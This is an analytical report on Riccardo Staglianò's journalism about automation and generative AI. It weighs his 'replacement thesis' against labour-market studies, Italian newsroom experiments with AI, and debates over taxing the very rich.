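# Riccardo Staglianò's journalism on generative AI since ChatGPT

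## The argument before ChatGPT: machines and middle-class jobs, 2016 to 2022

Riccardo Staglianò, born in Viareggio in 1968, is an Italian journalist who reports for Il Venerdì, the weekly magazine of the newspaper la Repubblica. He previously worked for the monthly Reset and the daily Corriere della Sera, and from 2000 to 2010 he taught new media at Rome's third university, according to the Festival della Mente, an Italian festival where he spoke in 2016. He was at first enthusiastic about the web. In 1994 he was translating Nicholas Negroponte's column in the American technology magazine Wired, and three years later he published a short book on the internet, *Circo Internet*. He welcomed the cheap flights, discounted books and free music, but later, though he cannot say exactly when, he began to notice the harm to travel agents, bookshops and newspapers. His books since 2016 cover automation,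 gig work, Airbnb and, in *Gigacapitalisti* (2022), the owners of the big technology companies.

The machines he wrote about in 2016 were not generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request after training on large collections of examples. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one kind, a large language model. As Frey and Osborne explain in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), the model learns which words tend to follow which from an enormous body of books, articles and websites, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Further training, based on people's judgements of its answers, pushes it towards replies that people find useful. One user asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm. The model had no programmed rules for sitcoms, but it gave more weight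 to the words that sitcom scripts contain and produced a scene in a café that included a joke.

### The replacement thesis

*Al posto tuo* ("In Your Place"), published by Einaudi in Turin in 2016, is subtitled "how the web and robots are stealing our work". Staglianò (2016) begins by granting the obvious objection that machines have taken jobs since the first industrial revolution and the world has survived. In the past, farmhands displaced by the plough eventually found work in factories that the extra wealth from ploughs had helped to create. Workers later moved from factories to services in the same way, according to the programme for a talk he gave in Florence, IRPET's *Presentazione del volume Al posto tuo* (2016).

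Haldane (2015), then the Bank of England's chief economist, called the two halves of this pattern displacement and compensation in *Labour's share*, a speech to British trade unionists. Machines displace workers, but they also make goods cheaper. People spend the savings on other things, and the firms that make those things hire.

Staglianò claims that the second half no longer works, because machines that once replaced only manual work now replace white-collar work (office and professional work) too. Someone who loses a factory job and looks for one in services finds an algorithm already answering the calls. This report uses the term "replacement thesis" for his argument that machines now do both kinds of work, so displaced workers have no sector left to move to. He extends it to doctors, lawyers, financial analysts, university professors and journalists. For journalism, he cites in the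 prologue the Chicago firm Narrative Science, which supplied software that wrote articles.

Staglianò's evidence that compensation has stalled is what he calls the Great Decoupling. Productivity and employment rose more or less in parallel for decades, but from about the early 2000s productivity kept climbing while employment flattened. The sociologist Giorgio Gosetti (2018), in *Guardare "dentro" il lavoro*, quotes the passage with interest but does not side with either those who foresee the end of work or those who expect it to move elsewhere, as before. His caution is fair, because the divergence fits Staglianò's account but a recession or a shift of production abroad could also cause it. Staglianò blames globalisation for part of the damage. In a passage quoted in Ciccarelli's *Anche i robot vogliono il reddito di base*, he argues that competition from Chinese workers impoverishes the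 blue-collar middle class first, and automation then does the same to office staff. He adds that workers face lower wages at best and the loss of their jobs at worst.

Staglianò links the web to winner-takes-all markets, in which one or a few firms get nearly all the customers and profits. His examples are Google, with over 90 per cent of searches, and Instagram, which served 300 million users with thirteen employees. This scale enriches the owners and, he argues, destroys mostly middle-class jobs. He sees consumers as complicit, since the people who enjoy free news and music are often the same people who mourn the loss of newspapers and orchestras.

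Staglianò writes that the web and robots, unlike earthquakes, will bury us only if we keep treating the progress they bring as beyond question and control. He calls the book a lover's criticism. He thinks stopping the technology is neither possible nor desirable, but he wants people to take back control of it.

### A ticket window in Rome

The book, which he flew some 100,000 kilometres to report, opens a few hundred metres from his home, at Rome's Termini station. Only 16 of the station's 24 ticket windows were left. Trenitalia, the railway company, told him it now had 104 self-service machines. A machine issued about 500 tickets a day and cost "some tens of thousands of euros", including maintenance, while a clerk issued about 200 in a shift and cost at least twice as much every year. Staglianò asks which of the two readers would bet on if saving money were the only consideration.

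He doesn't do the calculation, which requires some assumptions. Here, the machine costs €30,000 and runs every day, while the clerk costs €60,000 a year and works 220 shifts a year. His wording doesn't make clear whether the machine's price is a single payment or a yearly cost, so the table shows both, with a five-year life for a machine bought once.

| | Cost | Tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
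| Machine, one payment, five years' use | €30,000 | 912,500 | about 3 cents |
| Machine, same cost every year | €30,000 a year | 182,500 a year | about 16 cents |
| Clerk | €60,000 a year | 44,000 a year | about €1.36 |

The clerk's ticket costs between eight and forty-one times as much as the machine's. The €30,000 is a guess, but it does not affect the ratio, because Staglianò gives the clerk's cost only as a multiple of the machine's.

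This calculation leaves out the help a clerk can give with a muddled itinerary and the unpaid typing passengers do at the machines. Staglianò saw queues at the remaining windows, and girls waiting by the machines to help lost tourists in the hope of a tip. The calculation also assumes that clerks would otherwise have sold every ticket the machines sell, but his own figures are evidence against this. If the average holds at Termini, its 104 machines issue 52,000 tickets a day, whereas eight windows with three shifts each would have issued 4,800. Most of the machines' sales must have come from elsewhere, whether travel agencies, closed windows at other stations or new passengers.

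Trenitalia told Staglianò that the clerks had left their glass booths and offices to work in direct contact with customers. An official of the CGIL, Italy's largest union, told him that they had retired and had not been replaced. To his credit, Staglianò adds that the official's count of the machines was only a quarter of the real number. He does not settle which account of the clerks is right. He predicts that the company will soon start dismissing staff it no longer needs, though neither account describes a dismissal. If the union was right, the jobs disappeared through retirement, and the people who lost out were the younger ones whom the railway never hired.

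### The forecasts

Staglianò insists that the alarm comes from the world's best economists, not from him, so the numbers he borrowed matter. His lecture slides for *Al posto tuo*, which date from May 2016 or later, show 47 per cent, 5 million jobs by 2020 (from the World Economic Forum) and 15 million (from Andy Haldane) in very large type. The slides barely explain what these numbers measure.

The 47 per cent figure comes from *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013). They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from nine features of the work, such as how much persuasion, originality or finger dexterity it needs. They ran the model on 702 occupations, and those with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47 per cent of American employment in 2010. Frey and Osborne gave a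 time frame of "perhaps a decade or two" but wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, so there is no date by which the figure could be proved wrong. Critics have criticised the hand labels. *Behind the headline number*, for example, faults the subjective choice of which occupations count as fully automatable.

In their appendix, Frey and Osborne rate as low-risk five professions that Staglianò lists as threatened: physicians (a 0.4 per cent probability of automation), university teachers (about 3 per cent), lawyers (3.5 per cent), reporters (11 per cent) and financial analysts (23 per cent). Their model also predicted that computers would mainly replace low-paid, low-skilled workers. The study behind the most famous number in his lecture therefore supports the idea that a great many jobs are exposed, but contradicts his account of which ones.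 Ten years later, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had rated journalists' work safe, where Staglianò had considered it threatened, and asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation.

The figure for 2020 is a net one. The World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) forecast that 15 economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2.1 million between 2015 and 2020, with the heaviest losses in office and administrative work. The Forum had asked personnel and strategy chiefs at about 350 very large companies what they expected, and automation was only one of the causes they considered. They expected the number of jobs to grow in five of the economies, including the United States and Britain.

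Haldane's figure of 15 million jobs covers only Britain and has no deadline. It is not independent evidence, because the Bank's staff applied Frey and Osborne's method to British data. They multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and added up the results. Haldane said that "up to" 15 million jobs could be at risk, but a few paragraphs later he said that all such projections "may be far too pessimistic", which the slide leaves out. Another slide gives a figure of 7 million jobs by 2025 and credits only McKinsey, without naming a report or country, so the figure can't be checked even though the date has passed.

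The predicted wave of net job losses had not come by 2019. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and found that total employment grew in all of them, by 8.4 per cent on average. They included Germany, France and Italy, where the World Economic Forum had expected net losses. This is only a rough check on the forecast, because the forecast and the study cover periods that only partly overlap, and the pandemic distorts any comparison for 2020 itself.

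The risk scores did have some predictive value, however. Employment grew by 6 per cent in the half of occupations that the OECD had judged more exposed, against 18 per cent in the other half. Employment in one group of clerical workers shrank by 13.5 per cent, the worst result of the 38 occupations, but general and keyboard clerks, health professionals and legal professionals all did better than average. Up to 2019, automation seems to have slowed hiring in exposed jobs, many of them held by people with little schooling, while the professions on Staglianò's list had mostly avoided this slowdown.

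### Two objections

The 47 per cent estimate is weakest in treating each occupation as a block, because few workers do only one thing. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked instead at the tasks that individual workers perform. Even an occupation with a high risk score usually includes many tasks that are hard to automate, and they found only 9 per cent of jobs automatable across 21 countries. Their paper appeared in June 2016, after Staglianò's book. The OECD reports a later estimate, based on a similar approach, of 14 per cent on average and 10 per cent for the United States.

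He could answer with an argument that Frey and Osborne made in 2023. Lamplighters disappeared even though no one built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Engineers rearranged the work so that nobody needed to do the old tasks, and anyone counting the tasks a machine could do would have judged the job safe. The ticket machine at Termini is a good example, since it imitates almost nothing that a clerk does. The argument shows that a low share of automatable tasks does not protect a job, but it does not show that the 47 per cent figure was right.

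Staglianò replied to the broader objection, that technology has always replaced workers and work has always come back, in *Lavoretti* (2018), his book on gig work. The book argues that platforms such as Uber keep most of the gains and leave the people who do the jobs with crumbs. In the prologue he says that the combination of machine learning and unprecedented quantities of data is new. His example is Google Translate, which went from laughable to surprisingly accurate after absorbing the European Union's official translations. He also cites the economic historian Gregory Clark for the claim that wages fell after 1770 and took sixty or seventy years to start growing again. The history is less settled than that. Frey and Osborne cite Clark for the finding that real wages rose faster than output per head between 1760 and 1860, and other historians for stagnation in the early nineteenth century.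 Still, a weaker version of his point holds, because recovery can take longer than a working life.

Antonio Casilli, an Italian sociologist who teaches in Paris, disputes the idea that machines are replacing workers. In *Digital labour, automatizzazione e ruolo dei sindacati* (2017), he shared an interview he had given to the Corriere, under a headline denying that robots would steal our jobs. His book *Schiavi del clic* ("Slaves of the Click") came out in Italian in 2020. As Ciccarelli (2020) summarises it in il manifesto, automation, like Godot, never arrives. Behind the supposedly intelligent machine are millions of people doing piecework at a screen, and employers have used the threat of replacement to discipline workers since the nineteenth century. Casilli includes delivery riders, drivers, content moderators and people paid to click among these workers. Adapting a famous joke about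 computers and productivity, he says we see automation destroying jobs everywhere except in the employment statistics. In *IA: Evoluzione o Rivoluzione?*, a survey of the debate, Mandaglio takes Casilli's view to mean that fear of robots makes people accept lower pay.

The two men agree on more than the headline suggests, because both expect work to get worse and pay to fall. They disagree about whether companies still need the workers. If Casilli is right that they do, a warning like *Al posto tuo* risks serving employers' interests, and the remedy is to find the hidden workers and pay them properly. On Staglianò's view, better contracts will not help people whom nobody wants to hire. The scene at Termini offers some support for both views. Machines had replaced eight windows, but passengers were doing the clerks' job unpaid, with girls helping them for tips.

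## After ChatGPT: office work, creative work and newsrooms

Software could already write a few kinds of news when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in 2016 Staglianò had cited it as a sign that journalists were replaceable too. Large language models can draft far more, so they seem to offer stronger support for his replacement thesis, the claim that displaced workers now have no sector left to move to.

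Many of his articles since then are behind a paywall, and this report does not settle whether he has revised the thesis for language models. His newsletter, *Lo stato delle cose* ("The State of Things"), covers many other subjects. Reletter's directory entry, *LO STATO DELLE COSE*, lists 215 issues, with titles about a return to China, class struggle in Prato and the television series *Breaking Bad*. In the opening pages of *Hanno vinto i ricchi* ("The Rich Have Won"), Staglianò (2024) writes about political neglect rather than machines. He asks why Italy's politicians, above all on the left, never investigated how workers lost ground, and why the workers themselves complained so little. The comparisons below apply his 2016 argument to language models and are not his own.

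### From match reports to articles on anything

Narrative Science, the Chicago firm in the prologue of *Al posto tuo*, grew out of research at Northwestern University. Its customers included the Big Ten Network, an American sports broadcaster, which used the firm's software to update basketball and football results, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The Associated Press used a rival product, Wordsmith, to turn companies' quarterly figures and baseball statistics into stories, according to Prima Comunicazione, an Italian media magazine.

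In all these subjects, the facts are already in a table. The software reads the table, identifies what a sports reporter would notice, such as a late comeback, picks a matching angle and fills in sentences that people wrote beforehand. The figures in the story come from the table, so errors usually result from bad data or a faulty rule. The software can't cover a strike or a trial, because nobody keeps a table of what happened.

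A language model can write without the table. Given a reporter's notes from a picket line, it can draft the article, cut it to 200 words, translate it and suggest headlines. It can also draft the article without the notes and include a plausible quotation from a striker who doesn't exist, because nothing in the way it predicts words ties them to a source. The newer software does much more of the writing than the older kind, but it requires checking that the older kind did not.

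A model could have drafted Staglianò's chapter on Termini station from his notes, but someone still had to go to the station, get an answer out of Trenitalia, find a union official who contradicted it, and notice that the official's own count of the machines was badly wrong. Current models can do part of the work of finding sources, since they can search the web and read thousands of documents, but they are less useful for persuading a wary clerk to talk. Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. Italian law requires every newspaper to have a responsible editor, whom the courts can punish for failing to prevent offences such as defamation in its pages.

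Jobs could still be lost. Suppose ten reporters each spend 40 per cent of their time drafting, and a model halves that time. This frees a fifth of their hours, equal to the work of two reporters. The publisher can dismiss two people, wait for two to retire, or have all ten do more reporting. A newspaper that is losing readers has an obvious reason to cut the two jobs.

### Italian newsrooms

In March 2025 *Il Foglio*, a small Italian national daily, began a month-long experiment with a four-page edition written by AI, which it sold with the ordinary paper. Its editor, Claudio Cerasa, said that the software produced everything, including headlines and summaries, and that the journalists only asked it questions and read the answers. The Guardian (2025), in *Italian newspaper says it has published world's first AI-generated edition*, found the articles clear and free of obvious grammatical errors,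 but none of those in the news pages directly quoted a human being, as one would expect when nobody was out reporting for the software.

The experiment is a limited test of the replacement thesis. The AI edition supplemented a newspaper that its usual staff went on producing, so no one's job depended on the result. It did show that a model could fill news pages with readable prose, which Narrative Science's software could not have done outside a few subjects.

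Elsewhere in Italy the change has been more gradual. Carlo and Murru (2024) studied how journalists at the country's largest publishing groups talk about AI and what they expect from it. They describe a system at ANSA, the main national news agency, that produces drafts a journalist can edit. In 2025 Italian publishers were mostly still experimenting. Large staff cuts were a risk but had not happened. There were already possible signs that work was speeding up, some jobs were valued less and authors' rights were less protected.

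In the introduction to the Ordine dei Giornalisti's *Report 2025* (2025), Carlo Bartoli, president of the journalists' professional body, argued that journalists who demonise AI will shut themselves in an ivory tower and die out. He also warned that if the profession lets AI replace people in producing the news, it will become irrelevant and disappear. He pointed out that journalism survived the move from hot metal to computers. Staglianò had already answered this kind of reassurance in 2018, when he argued that machine learning on vast quantities of data is different from earlier machines. He was right about writing, because typewriters and word processors only changed how journalists wrote articles and could not write the articles themselves.

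### Freelance writers and designers

Freelancers are a good place to look for early effects, because a client who no longer needs them doesn't offer the next job. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used data from a large online freelance marketplace to compare people in occupations that ChatGPT could do, such as copywriting and proofreading, with people in less affected ones, before and after its release. The exposed freelancers got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Designers and image editors had similar losses after image generators were released. A strong record of past work did not protect freelancers from these losses.

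These losses are small and were measured within months of the tools' release, and the data can't show whether the same people found work off the platform. But the pattern fits Staglianò's 2016 warning about lower pay and lost jobs. It also combines gig work, the subject of *Lavoretti*, with the replacement of mental work by software, which he had covered in a separate book.

### The office jobs that nobody filled

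In the prologue to *Lavoretti* (Einaudi), Staglianò recalls that audiences at his talks on *Al posto tuo* used to challenge him by asking how anyone could speak of stolen jobs when the United States had full employment. Data since 2022 provide more support for his side of that argument than he had then.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best evidence, using payroll records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 13 per cent relative to people of the same age in the least exposed occupations. By July 2025, employment among software developers of that age was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

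The obvious alternative explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and led many technology firms to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a general hiring freeze should affect young workers equally whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI. The 13 per cent gap remained. The method can't rule out that a firm cut back on junior programmers in particular for some other reason, such as having hired too many during the pandemic. But the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, which overhiring does not obviously explain.

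Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed the book learning that graduates bring to a first job, but less of the know-how that people pick up over years of practice. If so, the replacement thesis needs amending, because Staglianò listed whole professions as threatened, while this explanation implies that newcomers to an occupation are more at risk than their older colleagues.

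Other researchers have found almost no effect on jobs or pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1 per cent. Carbonara (2025), reviewing the research in *L'impatto dell'IA generativa sul mercato del lavoro*, likewise reports that studies pooling many results find no significant average effect on employment or wages. Carbonara puts this down to the early and uneven spread of AI.

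These findings can be reconciled, because an average across all ages can hide a loss among the youngest, particularly if their older colleagues are gaining. The Danish data also stop in 2024, and models have become far more capable since. The null results are good evidence that ChatGPT did not cause a general collapse of office work in its first two years, but little can be inferred from them about 2026.

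The newest figures, which cover all ages, come from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause. The estimate assumes that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued. If office hiring was already due to slow, some of the 1.5 million jobs would be missing anyway.

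Even so, this is the closest thing yet to what Staglianò predicted, and it happened without dismissals, as the union official described at Termini. But the whole gap is just under 1 per cent of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States, while Staglianò's slide showed 47 per cent of jobs at risk.

The same study also counts against the second half of his thesis. While white-collar employment was shrinking, the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs, for an overall net gain of about 3.7 million, so the workforce as a whole had other jobs to go to. The totals don't show whether a graduate who failed to get an office job took one of the new ones, or what it paid. A would-be programmer who ends up working in a warehouse counts as employed, but Staglianò would not call that a success.

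The mood among graduates has soured. At several American graduation ceremonies in May 2026, students booed speakers who talked about AI. The New York Times described this in its introduction to *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (2026), a discussion between Acemoglu, Mollick and colleagues, but treated AI's overall effect on employment as still unclear.

### Forecasts for Italy

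Forecasts for Italy have the same weakness as the ones on Staglianò's slides. Orecchio (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, studiare ci salverà*, opens with a prediction from the Politecnico di Milano's observatory that AI will replace 3.8 million Italian jobs within ten years. The observatory was estimating how much work machines could do, and compared this with the 5.6 million workers it expected Italy to be missing by 2033 because of ageing, a gap the machines would not fill. Orecchio also cites the World Economic Forum's forecast of 14 million jobs lost worldwide in five years. As in 2016, this is a net figure, 83 million jobs lost minus 69 million created.

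The demographic argument is serious for a country as old as Italy, but it works only if machines take the jobs that nobody is available to do. A shortage of nurses does not help a 55-year-old bookkeeper who has been made redundant. Forecasts based on exposure scores can't settle this, because the scores measure what software could do, not what employers will choose to do. CNEL's *Intelligenza artificiale e mercati del lavoro* (2024), a report by Italy's national council for economics and labour, has a section on the limits of such scores and treats online job advertisements as a further source of evidence.

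### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, expected much less from AI than either its enthusiasts or its critics. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) forecasts the effect on the American economy over ten years by multiplying three numbers. About 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI. Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those within the decade, which makes roughly 5 per cent of all tasks. On each of these, the average saving is about 14 per cent of the total cost. Together they give the gain in productivity:

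0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

Extra investment brings the rise in GDP to around 1 per cent. Acemoglu calls this "nontrivial, but modest", according to the summary in *A new look at the economics of AI*, which De Martin (2025) sent to an Italian mailing list.

The second number is the least reliable. It comes from a study of computer vision, for which a firm often had to pay for its own system, but an office can rent a language model for a few euros a month. If firms found it profitable to automate every exposed task, the same multiplication would give 2.9 per cent, more than four times as much. Acemoglu also assumed that AI would not transform scientific research within the decade, which seemed a safer assumption in 2024 than it does now. The forecast runs to about 2034, so it is too early to call it wrong, but its inputs are based on the models of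 2023.

A modest forecast for productivity may be bad news for workers, because what Haldane called compensation depends on the savings that machines bring. If AI replaces a junior copywriter but saves the client only a little, the copywriter still loses the work, and there is little extra spending to create another job. The smaller the productivity gains, the more plausible Staglianò's fear about compensation becomes.

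Acemoglu thinks larger gains are possible, but only if the industry changes direction. In the conclusion, which Enrico Nardelli quoted in reply to De Martin, Acemoglu asks whether anyone needs models that write Shakespearean sonnets, when teachers, nurses and electricians could use reliable information that makes them better at their jobs. This is close to Staglianò's call in 2016 to take back control of the technology. Another member of the list, Daniele Quercia, thought the worry was overdone because AI would mostly assist workers, and noted that the American industries likely to adopt it most heavily were already short of staff.

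## Who owns AI and who gains from it: Staglianò on companies and wealth

Acemoglu forecasts how much AI will add to the economy, but not who will get the money. Since 2022, Staglianò has written three books for Einaudi about the very rich and the power that wealth brings. They are the best guide to his views on who owns technology, but a limited one to his views on AI, which the free extracts do not mention.

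### Three books about the rich

*Gigacapitalisti* (2022) takes its title from Staglianò's word for technology owners such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, whose wealth gives them political power. In the prologue to his next book, available on Einaudi's website, he recalls denouncing the "obscene" concentration of wealth in a small brotherhood of entrepreneurs and describing how their minds work, which worried him. He then took the argument round Italy as a stage monologue with about twenty slides. He used one to warn about Musk's decision to supply Ukraine with Starlink, a satellite internet service, after the Russian invasion. Staglianò agreed with the decision but objected to the way Musk made it, and he notes that the American press raised the same alarm almost a year later. Starlink is a good example of wealth becoming power, because nobody had elected Musk to a say in the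 war, but it doesn't concern AI.

The second-last slide led to *Hanno vinto i ricchi* (2024), whose title echoes Warren Buffett's remark that class war exists and the very rich have won it. The slide compared average wages in 22 European countries between 1990 and 2020, using OECD data. Wages rose by 276 per cent in Lithuania, which started from a low base, by 85 per cent in Ireland, 33 per cent in Germany, 31 per cent in France and 30 per cent in Greece. In Italy they fell by 2.9 per cent, the only fall in the chart.

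Whether Italian wages fell over the thirty years depends on the end year. The pandemic cut the hours people worked in 2020, and Staglianò says that the change in Italian wages rose above zero in 2021 before dropping below it again the next year. But Italy was still last in 2021, and a worker would hardly notice the difference between losing 3 per cent in thirty years and gaining 1 per cent, while German wages grew by nearly 1 per cent every year.

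Italian wages were held back for three decades before ChatGPT, so the chart can't be evidence of what generative AI does. More recent losses also have explanations that don't involve AI. In CGIL's *Lavoratori e pensionati sempre più poveri* (2025), the union's economists blame inflation and regressive taxes. When pay rises only to keep up with prices, workers can buy no more than before but may move into a higher tax bracket. About half of Italian employees were also waiting for a new contract.

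The 2026 book is *Tassare i milionari*, subtitled *Prendere ai ricchi per dare ai poveri* ("Taking from the Rich to Give to the Poor"). The blurb, in Heos.it's *Tassare i milionari* (2026), proposes a small wealth tax on the richest 0.1 per cent of Italians and claims that the richest 7 per cent pay less tax than an honest member of the middle class. This claim can only be true of tax rates, not of euros paid, and for rates it is well supported. Dalle Luche, Guzzardi and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Regressivity at the Top of the Italian Tax System*, found that rates fall within the top 7 per cent, and faster than earlier estimates had shown.

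In the first chapter, available as Einaudi's *Sempre piú disuguali* ("More and More Unequal"), Staglianò argues that capital has waged total war on workers for forty years. His most striking figure comes from an article in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore by Riccardo Gallo, a professor at Rome's Sapienza university. Between 2020 and 2023, workers' share of value added (the value an economy produces) fell by 12 points, while the part that went to profits grew by 14 per cent.

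A fall of 12 points in three years is very large. If workers had started with €60 of every €100, they would have ended with €48. Staglianò concludes that the cake grew but the people who had worked for it did not notice. This is possible, because at those shares the total paid to workers stays the same if the cake grows by 25 per cent, which is plausible when prices are rising fast. But 2020 is a poor year to start from. Profits usually fall faster than pay in a recession, so labour's share was probably unusually high that year and would have dropped in the recovery anyway. Staglianò also doesn't explain which firms Gallo counted. And ChatGPT existed for only the last 13 months of the period, so AI can have contributed little to the fall.

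He is less careful with another figure. Citing Valeria Cirillo of the University of Bari, he writes that the top tenth of earners receive 40 per cent of national income, up from 28 per cent in the 1980s, and concludes that inequality in real pay has risen by 43 per cent. But 43 per cent is the increase in the top tenth's share of income, which can include rents and dividends, so it doesn't measure pay specifically.

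The chapter comes closest to discussing technology companies when it cites Guido Alfani, who teaches at Bocconi University in Milan. He told Staglianò that globalisation has multiplied the opportunities to get rich, especially for digital businesses.

### From AI to inequality

Together, his 2016 argument about jobs and his later ones about wealth imply that AI lets firms produce the same amount with fewer workers, that the savings go to a few technology companies, and that their owners turn the money into political influence. He does not connect these arguments in these extracts.

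The decline in junior office hiring since 2022 gives the first step some support. But fewer workers per unit of output do not automatically mean a smaller share for labour, because the labour share equals average pay divided by output per worker. If AI raises output per worker by a tenth, the share falls unless average pay rises by at least a tenth too.

Replacement makes a lag likely. Acemoglu's average saving was about 14 per cent, so a task that used to cost €100 in wages would now cost €86 in software and computing. The economy would gain €14, but workers would lose €100 until they found other work. By this reckoning, though, Acemoglu's 5 per cent of tasks over ten years would shift at most about 5 percentage points of national income. Gallo reported a shift more than twice as large in three years, before AI could have had an effect.

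Who gets the €86 depends on how many firms compete to supply the software. In 2016 Staglianò expected winner-takes-all markets, and computing power does look like one, with a handful of firms as the winners. *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) records a July 2024 headline in la Repubblica that gave Microsoft, Google and Amazon 67 per cent of the cloud. Most small AI companies have to rent their computers, often from one of these three.

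Via Po Economia (2025) put Musk's fortune at $420 billion, Bezos's at $250 billion and Zuckerberg's at $240 billion, a total of $910 billion. But these owners got rich mainly from cars, rockets, shopping and advertising, and the figures don't show how much AI has added.

There is a serious case that competition will spread the gains. Several companies sell models that do much the same office work, and others publish models that anyone can download, so a firm that charges far more than its costs will lose customers. Suppose an employee costs €3,000 a month and a €20 monthly subscription saves 3 per cent of the employee's time, which is roughly what Danish workers reported in 2023 and 2024. The time saved is worth €90, of which the AI company receives €20, some of it to pay for computing, and the employer keeps €70. If the employer has competitors too, it will eventually have to pass much of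 this on to customers through lower prices.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a few AI owners must end up with everything. It answers Staglianò's worry about workers less well, because nothing in the example raises anyone's pay. A translator who has lost most of her clients gains little from being able to buy cheap translations. The competition also may not last. Training the best models is so expensive that few companies can afford it, and prices could rise again if the survivors stop undercutting one another.

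There are clear examples of the last step, from wealth to political influence, but few are specific to AI. *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* (Tafani, 2025) begins with the American lawyer Louis Brandeis's 1913 argument that a country which gives up on competition and regulates private monopolies instead is choosing a form of government, not just an economic policy. Starlink fits this description well.

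But states can make the companies pay. In July 2024 Agcom, Italy's communications regulator, ruled that Microsoft owed GEDI, the publisher of la Repubblica, about $791,000 for showing extracts from its newspapers in the Bing search engine in 2021 and 2022, or a little over $1,000 a day. Carrer and Chiusi call the ruling historic for Italy but think such sums are far below what journalism is worth to the platforms.

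### Taxing the very rich

Staglianò's main remedy is a wealth tax. The strongest objection to it is practical. Leonardi and Rizzo (2026), in *Un fisco più equo*, cite a European Commission study which found that recurring wealth taxes in Europe have raised little money and left many ways to escape them. To collect such a tax, the state has to know what each rich person owns and what it is worth, which is hard to establish for assets without a daily market price, such as family firms and paintings. Leonardi and Rizzo would rather tax inheritances and use the money to cut taxes on the middle class. Reichlin (2026), in *L'arma spuntata della patrimoniale e gli errori della sinistra sul Fisco*, also considers the wealth tax ineffective, but doubts that inheritance taxes do much about inequality.

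Liberati and Paradiso (2026), in *Tassare i ricchi*, accept that an extraordinary wealth tax may be appropriate, but they see the slogan "tax the rich" as an admission that the state has given up on taxing large fortunes through the ordinary system.

Dalle Luche and colleagues reach more encouraging results. They simulated several reforms of the Italian tax system under different assumptions about how much people would change their behaviour to avoid tax. They found that higher top rates on either income or wealth could reduce inequality and raise more revenue. This is a serious answer to the claim that such taxes can't raise money, but it leaves open the practical problem of finding assets such as paintings in order to tax them.

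A wealth tax is also politically difficult. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has ruled one out for as long as the right governs, L'Unione Sarda reported. In *L'improrogabile necessità di tassare la ricchezza*, Gianni (2026) writes that the centre-left parties were still struggling to agree on one in December 2026, even though a good number of the super-rich internationally support the idea. Gianni blames the right and Italy's economic elites for the resistance, which would fit Staglianò's view that wealth buys power. But in Jacobin Italia's *Tassare i super ricchi è il primo passo* (2026), Giacomo Gabbuti suggests that the real obstacle may be growing distrust of how the state would spend the money, in which case voters' doubts could stop the tax even without opposition from the rich.

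The tax also has a problem as a response to AI, because Italy can tax the people who live there, but Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg pay their personal taxes elsewhere. Even Giovanni Ferrero, whose family company makes Nutella and who tops the list of Italian billionaires Staglianò cites, has long lived in Brussels. If AI moves income from Italian offices to American shareholders, an Italian wealth tax will reach only Italian residents who own some of the shares.

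Staglianò also supports a minimum wage, which the governing majority blocked, and speaks well of the citizens' income, a benefit for poor households. He grants that neither would have cured the structural causes of Italy's weakness but is certain that they would have helped. His own 2016 book contains an objection to a minimum wage. A clerk at Termini already cost far more than a ticket machine, and a law that raises pay gives employers another reason to buy the machine. A benefit avoids this problem because employers don't pay it directly, but taxpayers fund it, and critics say it discourages people from taking jobs.

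None of these measures changes who owns the machines. The economist Wassily Leontief recalled that one answer for farmhands replaced by tractors was to own tractors themselves, and so keep part of what the tractors produced. A loan or a cooperative could pay for a tractor, but a data centre is too expensive for translators to buy jointly, although they could in principle own shares in one.

### La Repubblica and OpenAI

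Staglianò's suspicion of technology owners is not unusual at his newspaper, la Repubblica. For the Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights group, Carrer and Chiusi analysed 563 articles on AI that four dailies printed between May and mid-August 2024. They found la Repubblica more consistently critical than the Corriere della Sera, Il Sole 24 Ore and Il Giornale. La Repubblica treated AI as a political choice rather than a technological inevitability, and wrote a good deal about monopolies, copyright and Europe's dependence on American companies.

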